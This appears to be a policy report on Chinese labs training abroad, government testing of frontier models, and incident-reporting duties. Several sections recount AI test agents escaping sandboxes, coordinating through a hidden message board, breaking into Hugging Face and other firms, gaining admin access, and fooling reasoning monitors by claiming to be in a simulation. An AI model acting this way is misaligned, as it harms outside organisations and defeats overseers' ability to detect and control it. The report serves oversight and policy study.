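By November 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their newest language models in Southeast Asia. The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a Financial Times report, cites two people with direct knowledge. Training abroad had grown steadily since April, when the United States moved to restrict the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The companies leased space in data centres owned and operated by non-Chinese firms, according to Reuters' *China's tech giants move AI model training overseas to access Nvidia chips*. The Financial Times named DeepSeek as an exception that trained in China.

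Chinese engineers smuggled hard drives full of training data into Malaysian data centres to use the chips there, according to a June 2025 Wall Street Journal investigation recounted in CSIS's *Beyond the Matrix*. Bringing the finished model back to China is easier. A director of the data centre company GDS told Asia Times that American controls restrict chip shipments but not the movement of data or trained models.

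A New York Times investigation found that at least 29 of the 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were built by companies with Chinese part-owners or Chinese customers, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia*. One of these companies, Bridge Data Centres, which the American investment firm Bain Capital helped establish, opened a Malaysian site for ByteDance in 2022. Another, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips and had Alibaba as its main customer and financial backer. The count does not show how many of the 29 sites train frontier models, since a Chinese customer may use a site only to serve its app's users.

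This arrangement was under pressure by late 2026. Chinese companies hurried to rent capacity abroad in early November because they expected new American restrictions (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026)). The restrictions came on 19 November, and Nvidia then halted some sales to the region. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance began moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing to Chinese alternatives, according to four people cited in Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026).

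Outsiders can sometimes identify which chips a lab used, but they can't infer from that where it trained. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found traces of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips in Chinese models. The developers could have rented those chips in Malaysia or used them in China. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that two firms installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre.

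### What Beijing checks

China requires a check before many AI services open to the public. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice these requirements cover most public chatbots. The provider submits its test results, its question sets and an account of its training data, and officials can try the service themselves. More than 600 services had completed the process by November 2025.

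The assessment mostly covers what a chatbot says. The national standard for it, in force since November 2025, lists 31 risks, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, and infringement of privacy or intellectual property. The provider must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and test the model on at least 1,000 drawn from it. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse.

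A model could pass all this and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. The standard does not require the provider to give the model hacking tools and a target, or to measure how much the model helps a novice make a pathogen. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which the regulator backed in September 2025, does discuss loss of control and help with biological and chemical weapons, but it is guidance and does not set up a government test.

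The filing duty depends on where the service is offered, not on where the developer trained the model. If Alibaba trains a model in Malaysia and puts it in a Chinese chatbot, it has to go through the same process as for a model trained in Hangzhou. The Interim Measures do not cover models offered only to customers abroad, or research and internal use that does not serve the Chinese public. This is similar to the EU's market rule, which also does not cover a model that the company has not yet released.

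Chinese officials can ask for more than the filing contains. During an inspection, the Interim Measures require providers to explain the source, scale and type of their training data and to give necessary technical help. Beijing also influences Chinese companies informally. According to Asia Times, when the United States agreed to let Nvidia's H200 chips into China, the authorities asked large technology companies to consider Chinese chips first. Officials could presumably ask for a hacking test too, though there is no public evidence that they routinely do.

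Other rules affect what a lab can take abroad:

- Exporting "important data" needs a security assessment by the regulator. So does exporting personal information on more than a million people in a year, or sensitive information on more than 10,000. For smaller amounts, a company can often use a standard contract or, under measures in force since January 2026, a certificate.
- China's list of restricted technology exports includes some AI technologies, so sending a model or its algorithms to a foreign site could require a licence. In January 2026 the Commerce Ministry said it would review Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, under its export rules.
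- Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, also in force since January 2026, call for better monitoring and assessment of AI risks but do not prescribe a test before release.

None of these rules requires a lab to train in China. The data rules may explain why a lab would train a general model abroad on public text but refine it at home on its Chinese users' conversations.

### What Washington can cut off

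The US government has no authority over Alibaba based on nationality, so it relies on its control over the chips. On 13 May 2025, the day it announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department issued guidance on training. Under this guidance, a company may need a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign cloud operator if it knows the operator will use them to train a model for a Chinese client and that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The guidance also covers operators that later use their chips this way, and Americans who support the training.

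For an ordinary commercial model, a supplier would seldom have that knowledge. Renting therefore continued, and a Singapore-based operator described the business as "all legally compliant" (OODA Loop's *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*). Buying advanced chips, however, has required a licence for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries since November 2023, wherever they are (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed this in May 2026, in guidance that also let legitimate data centre operators continue their existing business.

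The November 2026 rule targeted the rental of computing power, and its licensing threshold of about 760 Nvidia H100 chips is low for frontier training. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second each, 760 chips would need more than a year to reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about ten years to reach California's. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule adds up capacity across data centres that are linked to work as one, so a lab cannot avoid the threshold simply by spreading a run over several sites.

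Operators that already supply more than this have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, and Commerce will judge applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for an app's users. ByteDance could therefore keep a large cluster abroad to run its recommender systems, but the operator would have to make sure that ByteDance did not train a frontier model there.

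Commerce can use these rules to slow or stop a training run, and operators have to find out who ultimately owns their customers. But the rules give Commerce no right to test the model. It could try to require a test as a condition of a licence, but Alibaba might prefer to train in China on Huawei chips, and Beijing would probably object to American officials examining an unreleased Chinese model. China's Commerce Ministry has already threatened countermeasures against the new controls (EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026)).

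### What Malaysia and Singapore can ask

Malaysia and Singapore have authority over the data centers they host and the companies that operate them, but their laws mainly cover chips, security and crime. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country, which lets the authorities ask where the chips are going. The permit does not cover chips that stay in Malaysia, and it would not reveal what a tenant trained on them.

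Malaysian cloud providers need a licence from the communications regulator, which can order companies to supply information relevant to its work. Under the Cyber Security Act 2024, operators of designated critical infrastructure must assess their risks and report incidents. A regulator might use these powers to ask about a cluster's customers or a theft of model weights. It would be hard to justify using them to demand a test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons.

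Singapore's position is similar. Its 2024 amendments to the Cybersecurity Act let the government designate major cloud and data centre companies, which would then have to report incidents and answer questions about their security. The authorities can also demand decryption keys when investigating serious crimes. In February 2025 they charged three men with deceiving server suppliers about who would use the machines, but training a model is not a crime.

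American pressure gives both countries more reason to ask who is renting chips than what a model can do. In its November rule, the Commerce Department warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip licensing (Bureau of Industry and Security). A Malaysian official who wants to avoid this needs to know who is renting the chips and how many there are, and the results of a hacking test would be of little help.

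### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

The US testing centre, CAISI, has published at least five evaluations of Chinese models or groups of models. All of them came after release.

| Models | Released | Results published | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | January to August 2025 | September 2025 | Behind American models in performance, cost and security |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 40% on the hacking test Cybench, against 73.5% for GPT-5 |
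| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | About 8 months behind the frontier; 32% on a set of hard hacking tasks, against 71% for GPT-5.5 |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | Overall level of GPT-5.2 (December 2025); hacking level of Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 32% on an exploit-writing test, against 24% for GLM-5.2 |

CAISI's evaluations cover much more than dangerous capabilities. For Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI also tested mathematics, general knowledge and censorship, and found the model heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English. The first DeepSeek study, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, also compared the models' costs and adoption. CAISI has measured hacking more directly than any other danger. On biology, its GLM-5.2 assessment reports that the model's safeguards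 blocked fewer sensitive questions than American models' safeguards did (CAISI (2026)), but this result doesn't measure how much the model could help someone make a weapon.

The DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation shows why an independent test is useful. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) put the gap at about eight months using its own suite, which included tests that developers could not have trained for. CAISI had committed to the suite in advance, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's reported scores to rule out errors in its setup. But its 32% figure for hacking is an estimate from a subset of the tasks.

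Testers came closest to giving an early warning with Kimi K3. Moonshot offered the model as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared four days before that deadline. The model did not achieve arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target program, in any of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best models achieved it in 20 on average. But it completed a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not block the attempts.

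If the results had been alarming, the British and American governments would have had four days to warn defenders or persuade Moonshot to wait, but neither could have ordered it to. The assessment was also narrow because Moonshot's hosting of the model limited which tests the institutes could run. Moonshot later published the weights (TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*).

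### Open weights and late tests

Once the weights are public, any government with enough chips and skilled staff can test the model as deeply and for as long as it likes. CAISI, for example, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented cloud chips. Singapore could examine a Chinese model this way even if the developer had trained it across the border in Johor without telling Singapore.

But criminals can download the weights on the same day, and no government can recall the copies. Safeguards then offer little protection, since anyone who runs the model on their own machines can remove them. In October 2026, Moonshot said it had deliberately limited the hacking ability of an upgraded Kimi model (China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026)). This should be more robust than adding a filter, but a government could only check whether it worked after Moonshot made the model available.

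*Red Lines*, a 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, proposes that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. CAISI's fastest assessment took seven days and covered only hacking. A quicker assessment would help companies decide whether to use the model and what to patch first, but it would be too late to influence the release.

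If the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by four to eight months, tests of American models give governments some warning of roughly what to expect from Chinese ones. That warning is available only while the gap lasts, and the UK's AISI cautions that its measurements do not predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in hacking ability.

CAISI has mainly tested models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, all with published weights. But the best-documented cases of training abroad involve Alibaba and ByteDance, which have kept some of their strongest models closed. A foreign government can test those closed models only in the form the company offers to customers, unless the company agrees to give more access.

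### An American lab in Abu Dhabi, a Chinese lab in Johor

An American lab that trains in Abu Dhabi can still give CAISI and the British institute a version without safeguards before release, as it would for a model trained in Texas. The US government cannot compel a test but can put heavy pressure on the company, as the letters to Anthropic showed. A Chinese lab that trains in Johor has no published agreement with either institute for such testing. The Chinese government requires a check before a public launch in China, but the check mainly covers dangers other than those that concern foreign governments, and China does not have to share the results.

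American pressure on a Chinese lab can also make its training harder to monitor. While the lab trains in Johor, the operator knows how many chips it uses and for how long, and the new rule gives Washington a way to ask for that information. If Washington refuses the licence and the lab moves the run to a Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia, the run will probably be slower, but American and Malaysian officials will no longer be able to track it. That may be a good trade for a government that mainly wants to hold back Chinese AI, but losing track of the run is a small but real loss for one that wants early warning of a dangerous model.

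## Who learns first that a model is dangerous?

The developer's staff almost always have the first evidence that a model is dangerous, wherever they train it, but they may not notice that evidence for weeks. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each found that models under test had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's models attacked, noticed the intrusion before OpenAI understood its own part in it. Laws requiring developers to warn a government mostly apply after something has gone wrong, so an alarming test result from midway through training could stay inside the company for months.

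### The usual order

When testing goes to plan, knowledge of a dangerous capability spreads roughly as follows:

1. The developer's training and safety staff see it in tests on checkpoints or on the finished model.
2. Executives hear about it when it could affect the release or the company's safety commitments.
3. Contracted testers get the model days or weeks before release, if they get it at all.
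4. Agencies in the home state, such as CAISI, test it in about the same period.
5. Selected companies get early access so that they can fix weaknesses in their own systems.
6. Foreign institutes, such as UK AISI, test it if the developer agrees.
7. Market regulators, such as the EU's AI Office, receive a report around the time the model goes on sale.
8. The public reads about it in the system card, the account of a model's tests that developers publish at release.

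The order in which selected companies and foreign institutes get access to a model can vary. UK AISI tested Mythos 5 before its release, but American partners had Mythos 5.1 before the institute did. The host state has no regular place in this order. It learns of a danger if the developer or the home government chooses to tell it, and the published terms of the Gulf deals don't require either to.

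A contracted tester may know that a model is dangerous but be unable to disclose it. Charnock and colleagues list non-disclosure agreements among the ordinary safeguards for outside testing. Depending on the contract, a tester with a worrying result might have to rely on the developer to tell a government.

The US government also seems to influence which companies learn early. Anthropic used to choose the partners for its Mythos models itself, through a programme called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar one called Daybreak. Both partner lists now need government approval, according to two people who spoke to CNBC (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). The White House called participation voluntary.

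### What a cloud operator can see

The cloud operator knows about a training run from the first day, but it may be among the last to learn that the model is dangerous. It can see signs of a large run in its electricity readings, but it can learn almost nothing from them about tests, because tests use far less power than training and look much like ordinary chatbot use.

The operator's computing records show who rented the chips and how many, and also when jobs started, crashed or restarted. If a customer suddenly halts a run, the operator can see that it stopped, but the records would look similar whether the cause was an alarming test result, a faulty batch of chips or a bug in the code.

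An operator can sometimes estimate a model's size even if the developer encrypts everything, because encryption hides a file's contents but usually not its length. With one common training method, a full checkpoint takes up about 14 bytes per weight, because the developer also saves the numbers needed to resume the run. If a 14-terabyte file appears in storage every few hours, the model probably has about a trillion weights, though the operator learns little from this about what the model can do.

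A network operator can see where data goes, how much is sent and when. A two-terabyte transfer from Abu Dhabi to Virginia might be a copy of a trillion-weight model. But the operator cannot read an encrypted test report sent over the same cable, and the report would be too small for anyone to notice.

Traffic reveals more when a model misbehaves. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), one of its research models scanned about 9,000 systems on the internet while looking for a way to complete a test. An alert operator might notice such scanning, particularly if the customer had said the cluster would stay offline, and so learn of an escape before the developer does. But in their first public accounts of the summer's break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic do not credit any cloud operator with noticing them.

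### How the break-ins came to light

OpenAI's staff saw warning signs about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) summarises the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. Around late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board inside the testing environment and agents going online without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the message board. The staff on call decided the evaluation could continue.

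The agents were inside Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July, according to a Reuters timeline retold in The News International's *How did OpenAI miss its own agent going rogue?* (2026). Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses AI to sort through security alerts, detected them. On 16 July the company disclosed the attack and said it had informed law enforcement. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) correctly attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent, but Hugging Face did not know whose model it was.

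OpenAI staff confirmed the connection from internal logs on the weekend of 18 and 19 July. The two companies spoke around 20 July, and OpenAI told the public the next day. According to Sabin, OpenAI's agents began another break-in on 19 July, this time into OpenAI's own systems, and eventually gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. OpenAI (2026) says that its security team discovered the unusual activity internally, while Reuters' sources say that the link to Hugging Face became clear only after the victim's public post. OpenAI said the Reuters report contained "several inaccuracies". Both accounts could be partly true, because staff had seen suspicious activity since at least late June and may not have connected it to Hugging Face.

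According to the public record, the victim was the first to warn any authority. Law enforcement knew about the attack by 16 July, at least two days before OpenAI confirmed its role. On 31 July, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee were still asking basic questions in a letter requesting a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026).

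Anthropic looked for similar cases because of OpenAI's announcement. It began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July, stopped all its hacking evaluations that day and identified three break-ins the next day. On 27 July it notified Irregular, the outside company that had built the tests, and contacted the victims. Two of them had not noticed the break-ins, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its findings on 30 July.

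Anthropic was slow to detect the break-ins but disclosed them fairly quickly once it knew, starting to tell the victims after three days and telling the public after six. The earliest of the three dated from April, and at least twelve weeks passed before anyone at Anthropic recognised it. The review also missed a break-in from January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found that one in August, while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluation group, and then extended its search to about 481 million records of model activity.

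Software can help with such a search, but it can be misled by a model's own reasoning. In Anthropic's tests, monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because the model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation and the monitors treated this as true. Newer monitors designed to block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

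On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that a test model had submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August through a public web form, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The department had not processed any of them. The government thus learned of the May application more than four months after it was submitted, though it is unclear when Anthropic found out.

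### Mythos 5, from first tests to Brussels

Mythos 5 shows how several parties can know different things about the same model. Its public record has large gaps, particularly before release.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Before 9 June | Anthropic tests the model's hacking ability and includes results in the system card; UK AISI also tests the model | When training ended, when staff first saw a worrying result, and when American agencies got access |
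| April or later, probably before 9 June | During a hacking test, Mythos 5 publishes malicious software and breaks into a security company's systems | The exact date |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for a smaller group | What each early partner knew |
| By 12 June | Another company's warning about a way around Fable 5's safeguards reaches senior US officials; Commerce orders Anthropic to cut off foreign users | When the other company found the bypass, and whether it told Anthropic first |
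| July | Mythos 5 acts against outsiders during a UK AISI test | When each government was told about it |
| 24 July | Anthropic discovers the earlier break-in by Mythos 5 | Whether any government had been warned |
| 27 July | Anthropic tells its testing partner and contacts the victims | When American agencies heard |
| 30 July | Anthropic tells the public | |
| 10 September | The European Commission announces that ENISA has access | When access began |

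The break-in probably happened before release, because Anthropic says it regularly runs such tests before releasing a model. If so, when the US government blocked Mythos 5 in June, neither the government nor Anthropic knew that the model had already attacked a real company. The government was responding to a reported bypass in Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, and it withdrew the order more than three weeks before Anthropic found the break-in in its records.

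The warning about the bypass reportedly came from Amazon, which supplies Anthropic with computing power. Amazon's servers would have helped little in finding the flaw, since people find jailbreaks by trying requests on a model. Still, a company outside the lab was able to alert senior officials within three days of the release. This informal route was fast, but it gave officials a poor basis for judging how serious the flaw was.

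The first automatic response to the break-in itself came from a public software library, whose security checks removed the malicious software after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had installed it. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the library's operators knew an AI model had uploaded the software.

### Duties to tell a government

Developers' duties to report vary a good deal. The main American and European rules compare as follows:

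| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Does internal use count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Knowledge that a model will pass 10^25 operations; a serious incident | The Commission, through its AI Office; national authorities too for some incidents | Two weeks for the notice about size; "without undue delay" for incidents | Disputed before the model is on the EU market |
| EU code of practice | A serious incident involving the model | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Same dispute as under the Act |
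| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident"; separately, assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority in an emergency | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; risk summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A safety incident | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Yes, if the model has a link to New York |
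| Executive Order 14409 | None; a developer may ask for an assessment | NSA and other agencies | None; up to 30 days' access before release to partners | Only if the developer volunteers the model |
| Task force requirement of 9 October 2026 | Security incidents and "rogue behavior" | The White House's AI task force | None published | Apparently yes |

Deadlines for reporting incidents generally start when the developer learns of the incident, so a 72-hour rule would not have revealed Anthropic's January break-in before August. It could only have limited how long the company waited to report it after finding it. Faster detection requires better monitoring and someone to read the alerts, and a short deadline may even give a company a small reason not to look too closely for incidents.

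SB 53's reporting triggers are also narrower than they sound. A loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the theft of a model's weights counts only if it has a similar result. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent could therefore steal passwords from a real company without triggering a report to California.

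The task force's requirement has the broadest trigger and the vaguest terms. According to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, companies must report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their products. Aydogan writes that the task force calls this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, though its statement specified no penalties. The requirement appears to cover internal tests, because the visa applications that prompted it came from a test model.

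How companies would report was also unclear in October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a system for early warnings about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It warned companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification", but without a deadline it is hard to judge whether a notification is late.

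Training abroad does not by itself remove any of these duties.

### A dangerous result on day 60

Suppose an American lab starts a large training run in Abu Dhabi in January 2027. It has signed the EU code, employs some of the run's engineers in New York and plans to sell the model in Europe. On day 60, a checkpoint turns out to be very good at breaking into a simulated company network. Nothing has escaped and nobody has suffered harm.

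- **Day 60.** Safety staff see the result. The cloud operator sees, at most, some small jobs running alongside the main one. The result is not an incident under either state law or the EU code, and the task force's order concerns misbehaviour rather than skill.
- **Days 61 to 67.** Staff repeat the test and brief the executives. The lab can ask the US government whether the model meets the classified threshold, or invite CAISI to test it, but does not have to do either.
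- **Day 74.** Two weeks have passed, and still no report of the test result is due. The lab should already have notified the Commission that the run would pass 10^25 operations, but that notice concerns the model's size.
- **By about day 150.** If the lab reports to California every three months and has assessed the risks of using the model internally, it must send the state a summary of that assessment. This could be the first legal duty to carry news of the result to any government.
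- **Release, perhaps day 200.** The AI Office gets a fuller report and the public gets a system card. The United Arab Emirates may learn of the result at the same time as everyone else.

A careful lab would tell CAISI within the first week or two, and many labs might. But the law lets the company decide whether to do so until quite late, and a lab that thought a rival was close behind might prefer to finish the run first.

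The timetable changes if the model also does harm. Suppose the checkpoint escapes from a test on day 70 and steals data from a German company. Suppose also that the lab takes a week to recognise what happened, about as long as OpenAI took in the Hugging Face incident.

- **Day 77.** The US task force expects to hear about it, though it has published no deadline.
- **Day 80.** New York's 72 hours run out, if the theft meets the law's definition of an incident.
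- **Day 82.** A report under the EU code falls due, if the breach is serious enough and the duty covers a model that nobody can buy yet.
- **Day 92.** California's 15 days run out, again only if the theft meets the definition.

The German company could notice the break-in on day 70 and call the police the same day. It probably wouldn't know which model had attacked it, and the police would have no obvious reason to contact a data centre in Abu Dhabi. The data centre's operator might alert the host state if the traffic looked suspicious. Otherwise, the host state would depend on the lab or the US government to tell it.

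A duty to report alarming results before any harm occurs would give governments more time to warn defenders. It would also produce false alarms, because more training can change a model and a test can turn out to be faulty. Agencies would have to keep the reports out of attackers' hands. A short confidential notice that a model had crossed an agreed threshold would avoid much of that danger, and the agency could ask for details if the result mattered.

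### Models that never reach release

Tests timed to release miss models that developers don't plan to release. OpenAI said that one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was an internal research prototype it had never planned to release, and Sabin reports that the prototype was the main driver of the intrusion. OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted the prototype.

Six models took part in the break-ins at outside organisations that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed between July and the autumn. Two were research models that neither company planned to release, and a third was an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6, so a test of the final product would not have examined these three.

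A model can also become dangerous during training. OpenAI found that during one training run its agents increasingly probed for weaknesses when their normal tools failed. Some received a reward for completing the task that way, which may have taught them to do it again. A test on the finished model might reveal this behaviour, but only after the agents had spent weeks probing the company's own network.

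Testing creates some of the risk, since testers often remove a model's safeguards and then ask it to attack something. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour it found in July. Without those safeguards, an internal model in a poorly sealed test can be more dangerous than the same model after release.

A model should still be tested separately before release, because release gives it far more users, including criminals. An internal model has fewer users, and the company can usually shut it down, as OpenAI did. But the company has to notice the problem first, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and left before staff connected the attack to them.

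Tests before release can also miss a danger because they leave out the situation that would reveal it. Anthropic's audits gave no warning that Mythos 5 would behave so recklessly, because the company had never tried a hacking exercise with mixed signals about whether the target was real and no permitted way to succeed. When it later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Anthropic is unsure how well these figures predict behaviour outside a simulation, but future testers now know to check for this behaviour.

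Outsiders who work inside the company throughout development could catch more. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. METR will publish its risk assessments, and its staff can ask about a model's recent behavior before the model is released. They could follow a training run in Abu Dhabi from California if the company let them see its records.

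This arrangement makes a second group of people among the first to learn that a model is dangerous, which is an improvement on a few days' access before launch. But Anthropic grants the access and could presumably withdraw it. The announcement also doesn't say whether METR may take an urgent concern straight to a government if the company disagrees.

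## What agreements between governments would secure testing?

In early December 2026, no published agreement between governments entitled any of them to test another country's model before release. Governments had signed declarations in favour of testing, and researchers had proposed stronger arrangements. Any arrangement must deal with three problems. A government may classify the results of a test, the home state may want to keep a new capability secret from other states for a while, and a developer may move its training to a country with weaker requirements.

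The most promising precedent is bank supervision, which divides duties between authorities in a bank's home country and those in the countries where it operates. A similar agreement for AI would work only if the countries where a model is marketed were willing to refuse models whose testing they did not trust.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

In September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the head of the European Commission endorsed compulsory testing. Their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), calls on companies to adopt "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. The foreign ministers of the United Arab Emirates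 and Bahrain signed, so two Gulf states that host data centres support compulsory testing on paper. But the statement does not specify which government would enforce it, and the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list of signatories published on 21 September.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as signing that day, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The next day's list, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out one of the ten companies, Sakana AI. Neither list includes the UAE or Saudi Arabia. *AI firms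 sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Developers also promised to have ways of shutting a model down, including during training and internal use. Their promise to support outside testing is weaker because it applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", so a company could decline a particular test and still claim to have kept its word. The French group CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth, which is a fair criticism of the promise on testing.

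In September, the United States and China made a narrower deal to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for communicating about incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Such a channel could help after a model escapes or attacks someone, but it does not provide for tests before release.

At the end of a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common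 methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

The United States is unlikely to accept a binding UN framework. President Trump told the General Assembly in September that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026)). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council the same week against a drift towards "global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A UN framework could still produce shared test methods, but without American support it would have little influence over most frontier developers.

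### Testing duties in chip agreements

The United States could include a testing requirement in the agreements that let a country buy advanced chips. The UAE, for example, could promise that no developer would start a very large training run in Abu Dhabi without notifying both governments and agreeing to a pre-release test. In return, it would get a steadier supply of chips. This would go further than a condition on one seller's licence, because the host government would have to enforce the requirement under its own law.

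*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty would bar countries without certified rules for frontier AI from importing advanced chips.

The US government would secure testing of models that its export rules do not cover, including those that Emirati or French developers train in the Gulf. The host would gain supply and could bargain for early warning about dangerous models. A market state such as Germany would gain only if the agreement let the two governments share results with it.

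The penalties available to each side are far too drastic for one missed test. Just Security pointed out in 2025 that the United States could restrict export licences if a Gulf state broke its promises, while the Gulf states could freeze payments or turn back to Chinese suppliers. A better agreement would have smaller penalties, such as suspending one developer's use of the cluster. It could also deliver the chips in stages and tie later deliveries to testing, just as Just Security suggested tying them to progress on data centres in the United States.

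A developer could avoid a testing duty by training in a country with a looser agreement. Just Security expected some countries, particularly in Southeast Asia, to be attracted to the Gulf's strategy of courting both Washington and Beijing, which could lead them to compete by offering easier terms. The United States could prevent this by putting the same testing clause in every agreement, though developers might then ask why the clause did not also apply to training in the United States.

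### Accepting another institute's results

Governments could also agree to rely on each other's tests. American and European medicines regulators can accept each other's inspections of drug factories under an agreement that took effect in 2017. For a model trained in Abu Dhabi, CAISI could run the main tests, and the British institute and the EU's AI Office could accept its report.

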